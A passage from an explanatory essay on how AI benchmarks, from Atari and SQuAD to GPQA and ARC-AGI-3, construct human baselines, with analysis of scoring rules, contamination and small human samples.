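Agents have since come closer to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists two agents with median scores just above 50% of the world record, one of them after 200 million frames. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a mean score of 11,236% on the tester's scale for a leading agent, compared with about 123,000% for the records. It concludes that claims of superhuman play hold only against the two-hour baseline.

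That conclusion is right, but the record baseline is also biased. Like the expert baseline in *TasteVal*, it combines different people's best results and compares them with an agent's average. An agent at 3% is far below the best human play but may still be well above most people who try the game.

### Fifty-seven players, not one

Neither baseline addresses the larger problem that no single Agent57 network played all 57 games. DeepMind used the same learning method and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. A network that had mastered Skiing could not play Boxing, whereas a person who learns Boxing can still play Skiing. The full set of human-level scores is therefore evidence that the method is general, but not that any one network is.

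Even within one game, a human-level score can depend on a shortcut. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can find the ball by watching the paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty unchanged. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, all the cars stop.

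About 130 ordinary players were recruited online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. The players' scores rose on the altered versions of 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist, and fell more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. The agents did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

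Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 changes because most agents failed on them and people seemed likely to cope, so the results don't measure how often agents fail on altered games in general. On a wider set of changes to 17 games, IMPALA still averaged above the expert human baseline. But the experiment shows that two players with the same score on the original game can have learned very different things.

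General-purpose models that accept images come closer to being one player, since the same model can attempt any game from written instructions. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 Atari games, pausing the action while the model chose its moves. Specialist agents were available for 16 of the games, and a specialist came first on 14 of them. The general-purpose models often misjudged which way an object was moving, or repeated a sequence of moves after the screen had changed. Stronger general-purpose models have appeared since.

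### Sampling from the games people play

Atari's designers made their games for people, but 57 titles for one console are a poor sample of all such games. Two benchmarks from 2026 draw on wider collections.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu et al., 2026) sets 170 tasks in 34 browser games from five genres, including Tetris, Minesweeper and a Minecraft clone. Its human baseline comes from two computer science postgraduates. One had never seen the games and made 64.1% of the possible progress. The other had studied the rules and practised the controls, and made 82.6%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made 41.9% under the same limit of 100 actions per task. The model was clearly behind both of them, but the students' scores differed by 18.5 points, nearly as much as the 22.2 points between the novice and the model. Two people are too few to show where a typical player would score.

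*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) more ambitiously proposes to measure general intelligence by how well a system learns any game that people might design and enjoy, and it treats the commercial charts as a sample of those games. The researchers took the top 100 games in five App Store categories in each of 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. They kept popular, highly rated titles and had an AI model pick out those with a clear score that a person could play within a few minutes and with little specialist knowledge. Another model then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them, which the researchers played and corrected.

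The human sample is also much larger than Atari's. The 106 online participants each played 10 randomly assigned games for two minutes, which gives about 10 or 11 players per game. The median player's score is set at 100. Seven models played the same games, which paused every second so the models could choose their moves. The best model had a geometric mean of 8.5, and each model scored below 1 on 30–40% of the games.

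The geometric mean prevents a few huge scores from hiding failures, but it is sensitive to how the failures are scored. *AI GameStore* raises any score below 1 to 1. A model that scored 25 on 65 of the games and almost nothing on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.1 with that floor and 3.6 with a floor of 0.1. Its ordinary mean would be about 17. The model would be far below the median player by all three measures, but the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of mean and floor.

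The sample is also narrower than the idea behind it, because the filters removed long games and games that reward existing knowledge. Two minutes is too short to test whether a player improves over days. The seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were well behind the best available by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests longer practice, but on only one game, an obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. A player gets ten playthroughs, can take notes, and is scored on the better of the last two. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and kept the results of the 13 who didn't drop out early. Early models hardly improved with practice. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra's average was above the human median. In one version of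 the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

GPT-6 Astra first achieved its high scores with a card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy. The best human player used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card and retested the model, but the human scores date from before the ban, so the published comparison probably favours people slightly.

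## Language tests and expert exams

Most people can play a simple Atari game, and ordinary readers could answer the questions in the first widely used language tests. As programs passed each test, researchers wrote harder questions, and fewer people could supply the human baseline. By 2026, some tests consisted of questions that nobody had answered.

### SQuAD and the scoring of agreement

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, has 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text in the passage, so a program has to find where the answer begins and ends.

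Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) based the human score in *SQuAD* on at least three answers to each test question, collected from different workers whom they advised to spend about 24 seconds per question. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. The attempt exactly matched one of the others 77.0% of the time.

They also used a more lenient measure, F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

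F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the attempt's words that appear in the key, and R is the share of the key's words that appear in the attempt. For example, one worker marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". If the first is the attempt and the second is the key, P is 1 and R is 0.5, because the rule ignores "the". F1 is then 0.67, while the exact-match score is zero. The human F1 over the whole test set was 86.8%.

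Rajpurkar and colleagues stated that this figure came from agreement between annotators, and that most mismatches involved inessential words. Both workers in the monsoon example had evidently understood the passage. But the results table labeled the figure "human performance", and later readers took it as a measure of how well people read.

The method also favours programs. Suppose every question has two equally good answers, and three workers and a program each pick one at random. A worker's answer matches at least one of the other two workers' answers 75% of the time. The program's answer can match any of the three, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time. The program scores 12.5 points higher without giving better answers.

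In January 2018, programs passed the human exact-match score on a revised version, SQuAD 1.1. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) gives scores of 82.44 for Alibaba's program, 82.650 for Microsoft's and 82.304 for people. The test set had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead over people was about 13 questions.

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the headlines claiming that they were. It quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the questions rather than people's abilities. The workers who took part earned about six cents an answer. On one question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others chose "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score.

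*NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, measured human performance on SQuAD differently and reported an F1 of 80.7%, compared with the 90.5% that SQuAD's creators had measured. The best published program at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points behind people by NewsQA's figure and 13 by the SQuAD creators' figure.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, conceded that scoring a single person had probably underestimated human accuracy on the original SQuAD. For SQuAD 2.0 they took a majority vote of about five workers per question, and added 53,775 questions that looked answerable but weren't. A program that trailed people by 5.4 F1 points on the original test, which never required it to detect a missing answer, trailed them by 23.2 on the new one.

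### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine language tasks into one score. In some tasks, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in others whether two sentences mean the same thing.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) provided a human baseline for GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Online workers practised each task on 20 examples, then labelled up to 500 of its test items. The majority answer of five workers was used as the human answer. People scored 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model in May 2019. By early July, the best model had reached 88.4.

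Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative, and their results support this. One task asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. BERT, a Google language model, beat the workers by 12.6 points after training on 364,000 examples of this task, but scored about 8 points below them when Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 500. Better-qualified people also scored higher than the workers. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the online workers.

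*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers should still be able to do. People scored 89.8. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's model of that name scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and that a combination of several such models scored 90.3 a week later. The table compares the combined system with people. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

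| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| Whether a speaker is committed to a claim (CB) | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| Picking a cause or effect (COPA) | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Filling in a name in a news story (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
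| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa scored below people on five of the eight tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. DeBERTa's lead in the average depends on MultiRC alone. Without that task, people would average 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

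MultiRC also has one of the most doubtful human scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how SuperGLUE's creators and their predecessors had tested people. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so even a careful reader who treats the two as equivalent will get one wrong.

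They found a similar problem in BoolQ, where one question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad. People answered only 100 of the 3,245 test questions, while programs answered all of them. On 100 questions, a score of 89% has a standard error of about 3 points, twice DeBERTa's lead on that task. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others.

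Programs could also exploit patterns that people had no chance to learn. On several datasets that test whether a second sentence follows from a first, programs did surprisingly well when given only the second. The workers who wrote the examples had often produced contradictions by adding a negative word, so a program could guess the answer from that word alone.

Some flaws raise the human scores. Most of SuperGLUE's come from five people voting, which usually gives better answers than one person would, so they are higher than a typical worker's score would be. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but added that nobody had shown people to be better either.

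*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) used the geometric mean instead, which put people back ahead of DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6. The reversal evidently comes from two small diagnostic tests that the recalculation included and the official score left out. On the eight tasks in the table alone, DeBERTa still has the higher geometric mean, 89.9 to 89.1.

### MMLU and the estimated expert

Researchers next turned to school and professional exams, on which programs still did poorly. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3, the largest language model tested, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and random guessing would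 score 25%.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, the human baseline that people usually quote. No group of experts took the test, and the figure combines exam results with guesses. Where a subject's questions came from a real exam with known results, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such results, they made what they called an educated guess.

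In December 2023, Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU and was the first model to exceed human experts on the test. Its lead was 0.24 points, or about 34 of the 14,079 test questions. The expert score was an educated guess, so its margin of error can't be calculated, but it is surely wider than 0.24 points. The answer key is also uncertain, since *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found mistakes in a non-negligible share of a hand-checked sample of questions.

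### Questions already in the training data

Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice papers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a model may have read a question and its answer long before the test. Researchers call this contamination. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would answer a share *a* of the rest correctly, its score is

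c + (1 − c)a

A model that can answer 75% of unseen questions but has memorised a fifth of the test scores 80% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). The people who take a test to set the human baseline have usually not seen the questions, so this contamination raises only the model's score.

Seeing test questions in training can raise a model's score substantially. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model called BART answered WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, from memory. It got 76% right when the question had appeared in its training data, and under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had.

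Training on text that merely resembles a test can also raise a model's score. Google's researchers gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the training examples of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its score on the separate validation questions rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% they measured for GPT-4. The extra steps made the model familiar with the kind of web page HellaSwag's creators drew on, but hardly improved its common sense.

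### GPQA and its five human scores

Rein and colleagues designed GPQA to be "Google-proof", so that a clever outsider with a search engine would still fail. It consists of 448 new four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. In their tests, as summarised in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

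GPQA therefore has scores from real experts who answered the actual questions, which MMLU lacks. But people cite several other human scores for GPQA, partly because most laboratories now use only GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset.

| Human score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | All 448 |
| 65% | Experts in the question's field | All 448 |
| 74% | The same experts, leaving out clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | All 448 |
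| About 70% | Experts | Diamond |
| 81.3% | Experts | Diamond |

The last figure comes from LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, and it probably overstates what a new group of experts would achieve. Diamond is supposed to contain the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the checkers' answers helped decide which questions were included, as with the 90.8% for *Humanity's First Exam*. If that rule had been applied strictly, the checkers would have scored 100%. The selection must therefore have been looser, perhaps counting experts as correct if they agreed with the official answer after seeing it.

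Testing a new group of experts avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and reports that o1 was the first model to beat them, scoring 77.3%. Romero and colleagues give about 70% for experts on Diamond, which probably comes from this retest and is the most useful of the five figures for today's comparisons. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

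Websites sometimes report human scores for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes GPQA Diamond as 198 questions on which experts achieve 65% and non-experts 34%, but both numbers belong to the full GPQA set. The 34% figure is impossible for Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the subset includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their average can't be above 33.3%.

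### One model against three experts

The 65% on GPQA is the combined score of physicists, chemists and biologists who each answered questions in their own field, whereas a model answers the questions in all three.

Suppose a test covers *n* fields equally, and a specialist scores *e* in one field and *g* in each of the others. That person's average is

(e + (n − 1)g) / n

With GPQA's figures, a physicist who scores 65% in physics and 34% in both chemistry and biology averages (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or about 44%. A chemist and a biologist would average the same. A model that scored 55% in every field would be below the expert baseline and below each specialist in their own field, but its average would be higher than any of theirs.

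By this calculation, models overtook individual experts before they overtook the expert baseline. On Diamond, someone who scored 70% in one field and 33.3% in the other two would average about 46%. Vals AI lists a score of 50.3% for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released four months before o1 beat the recruited experts.

The gap widens as a test covers more subjects. On MMLU, a person who scored 89.8% in one subject and matched the online workers' 34.5% in the other 56 would average 35.5%, well below GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020. This estimate is too low, because a professor of physics would do much better than 34.5% on high-school mathematics and probably on many other subjects. But nobody is in the top 5% of candidates in all 57 subjects, which include medicine, law and accounting.

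The right comparison depends on its use. A chemist deciding whether to trust a model on a chemistry question needs to know how it compares with other chemists, so the specialist's 65% is the relevant figure. A claim that a model knows more than any person compares it with one individual across all the fields tested, so the lower figure applies. The expert baseline is harder to beat, which makes it a cautious choice, but it describes a group of specialists who each answer only questions in their own field.

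### Where GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam stand

On 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's table for GPQA Diamond with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. These scores are about 25 points above the recruited experts' score. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

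The remaining errors may be due more to flawed questions than to the models. LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. A model that answered all 182 valid questions correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the others by luck would score 94%. If the estimate is right, a higher score is not good evidence that a model is better at science, because it could come from luck or contamination.

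Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to create a test that would stay difficult as models improved. Its 2,500 specialist-vetted questions cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its creators keep an additional set private. In February 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI's research agent had set a record of 26.6% (McKenna, 2025). Later models have scored higher.

The exam has no measured human baseline comparable to GPQA's, and building one would be extremely hard. Its questions cover hundreds of subjects, so a fair test of experts would need hundreds of small panels, each answering a handful of questions. Testing individuals on the whole exam would be easier but would produce very low scores. If a specialist got 90% in one of 100 equal subjects and 5% in the rest, their average would be just under 6%.

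The agent's score of 26.6% measures its performance against an answer key that hundreds of specialists compiled together. McKenna suggested that AI might therefore already have come over a quarter of the way to the limits of what people know, but the agent may already have been well ahead of any one of the specialists. A score of 100% would still only mean that it had matched what people collectively knew.

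### Problems that nobody had solved

In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI declared the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete. These tests use text-only questions that are easy to mark and that human experts can answer within a few hours. Epoch AI advised dropping at least one of these requirements, for example by setting tasks that are beyond human experts.

Some such tasks still allow a comparison with people. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. If people have already made a program twice as fast and a system makes it three times as fast, the system's lead can be measured, and a later system can improve on it.

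Unsolved mathematical problems differ from exams because each problem is either solved or not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and whose proposed solutions a computer can check. Contamination is much less of a worry because training data cannot contain an answer that nobody has found. OpenAI argued in December 2025 that new discoveries are ultimately the most important benchmark of an AI system's scientific ability.

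The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from Lean's community, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the achievement isn't purely a machine's.

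As evidence of what AI can do, this computer-checked proof is far stronger than another point on GPQA. As a comparison with people, it gives almost nothing to measure. The human score on the problem was zero, and so is the score for random guessing. Putting these into the formula for the human-normalised score from the Atari games gives

100 × (1 − 0) / (0 − 0)

which has no value. Averaging over many open problems doesn't help, because the human score is zero on each of them. The zero also comes from how people choose the problems. When a mathematician solves one, it stops being an open problem, so people score zero on the problems that remain, however many others they have solved.

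## The ARC-AGI puzzles and their human testers

Unsolved mathematical problems have no human score for a machine to beat. By contrast, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released puzzles in 2019 that ordinary people could solve without preparation but programs could not. His ARC-AGI benchmarks have a stronger claim than most to measure general capability, because he designed the tasks around a definition of intelligence.

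### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce one by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training. Agent57, for example, needed the equivalent of 41 years of play to beat the human tester at Skiing. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead: how well a system does at new tasks relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

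A test of this ability needs tasks that the test-taker has never practised and that don't reward specialist knowledge. Chollet's puzzles therefore rely only on "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists think people have from early childhood. It includes the ideas that objects hold together as they move and that a closed shape has an inside and an outside.

In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops the benchmarks and runs an annual contest. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition concerns only how efficiently a system gains new skills, whereas Burnell and colleagues' covers all human cognitive capabilities. It also requires a human baseline, because nobody can tell whether a system learns as efficiently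 as people without measuring how efficiently people learn.

### The grid puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

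People take about 30 seconds per task on average. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University tested 1,729 people online on the 800 public tasks, allowing three attempts at each task. People averaged 64.2% on the harder half, but for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution.

Programs did much worse for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power.

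ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in each task, and people's average time rose to about 300 seconds. The foundation tested more than 400 untrained people in large sessions and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. It describes the set as 100% solvable, although people succeeded in about 60% of their attempts.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that system, several AI agents each write a program that transforms the grids and test it on the examples, and another agent reviews and revises their answers.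 It uses an openly available model and runs without internet access on four modest graphics processors.

These scores may be due in large part to practice. The hidden tasks closely resemble the published ones, so a developer can have a model generate similar tasks, check its solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The foundation believes that this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, which was not in the prompt. A model with that much practice can match a person's score without learning as efficiently as the person, who had never done such a puzzle before.

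### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make that kind of preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games, or environments, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions and aren't told what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

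Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also checked that the environments differed. They considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

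The foundation published 25 environments as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private ones, called "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks. The other half are for the contest.

### The people in San Francisco

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which the foundation tested 458 members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco. The technical report gives 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. The foundation did not select people for any special skill or tell them that the test was related to AI.

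In each 90-minute session, people attempted about nine environments on average. They could restart a level but had only one attempt at each environment, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The single attempt matters because the benchmark is supposed to measure learning, and anyone on a second attempt has already learned something about the environment. The foundation removed the sessions of a small group who quickly abandoned hard games to look for easier ones.

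Participants received $115–140 for the session and $5 for each environment they solved. This rewarded them for solving many environments quickly but not for using fewer actions, even though the benchmark scores the number of actions. Some people restarted levels to find a shorter solution anyway, but the human action counts are probably still higher than they would have been if the foundation had paid people to use fewer actions.

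The sample is large for an AI benchmark, but everyone in it was free to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in one American city, and only about ten of them played each environment. The ARC Prize Foundation itself calls this a "small uncontrolled panel".

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation kept an environment only if at least two people had independently completed every level, and sent the others back to their designers for revision. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments follows from this selection rule.

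The rule doesn't require an environment to be easy for most people. If each person has a probability *p* of solving it and ten people try, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

For an environment that only one person in five can solve, this comes to 62%. Most environments of that difficulty would therefore pass.

ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public environments show how often people succeeded. A play counts as a solve only if the person finished every level.

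| Environment | Plays | Solves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Most attempts failed. One environment, lp85, had far more plays than the others, but it hardly affects this result, since the average success rate is 45% when each environment counts equally. The share of players who succeeded was above half in only six of the 25 environments.

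The 100% and 42% figures are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is the score of a panel that gets credit for an environment when any two members solve it. The second is the chance that one randomly chosen attempt succeeded. A system that solved half of the public environments would look far below human level by the first measure and slightly above it by the second.

The 42% also understates how much people learned. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels, but only two completed all nine. Most of the others had evidently figured out how the game worked and then got stuck or ran out of time.

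These figures may not apply to the private environments. The technical report describes the public set as easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set. The foundation has not published a similar table for the private environments, so outsiders can't check either description against the human results.

### How the score works

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions in the human baseline, *h*, and the number the model used, *a*. The level score is

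S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If people needed 10 actions, a model that used 100 scores (10/100)², or 1%, and a model that used 20 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. The formula in the technical report has the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level.

A model that completes only the easy levels scores poorly because later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so in a six-level environment the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. A model that finishes the first four levels exactly at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%. The final score is the average over all environments.

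To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The example of 100 actions against 10 therefore shouldn't occur in an official test, where the lowest score for a completed level is about (1/5)², or 4%.

At launch, *h* was the action count of the second-best person on each level. Critics objected that this compared models with an unusually good player, and that a system as able as an average person would score far below 100%. One critic calculated that a typical person who solves 60% of the levels and needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. Others thought squaring the ratio made scores impossible to interpret, since 5% could mean that a model had solved a few levels well or many inefficiently.

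Chollet replied that the formula was meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels, and that it followed a standard measure from robot navigation. He said that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, so they were hardly an elite, and that even the best of them needed many more actions than the shortest possible solution. He thus answered the charge that the testers were too good, but not the complaint that "human level" on this scale is well above what most of them achieved.

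In April 2026, the foundation changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player's result to the median player's, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It had found that the second-best result could depend on luck, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest solution. Under the old cap, a player who was well ahead on every level but one still ended below 100%. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

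The new baseline is the median of only the people who completed the level. On a hard final level, switching to the median makes little difference. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it, and the foundation's rule uses the slower of two finishers, so the baseline there is still the second-best player. The same is true of the last level in five of the 25 public environments, and last levels have the most weight.

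The score that the testers would get is a better reference for an ordinary person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48%. A model that scores 60% on the public set is therefore probably ahead of the average tester, though the official scale makes it look little more than halfway to human level.

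### From below 1% to the baseline

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private environments, the highest of four leading models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

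OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it receives, what it can keep in memory and how it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

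Further results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores for three newer models, including the first 100%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
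| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs, because a model that beat the baseline on so many levels could not score as low as 62.7%. The remaining 4% barely lowered its result, because a level can score up to 115%, which can make up for a weaker level in the same environment.

That is strong evidence that Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as the people who finished them. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is roughly right for the private environments too, Astra's score is also far above the average tester's, and even the standard-harness score of 62.7% is above it.

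The contest systems, which run offline on limited hardware, were not far behind. Faisal reports that a team from Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts while it plays. But its developers built it for these benchmarks, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from an ordinary commercial model.

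### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI made its criticism in July, just after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most about 42 pictures. People need about 50 actions to complete one level of the environment vc33.

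OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier play instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it uses the same two settings in its own products. It estimated that the average human tester scores 48%, so the model went from roughly a quarter of that score to four-fifths.

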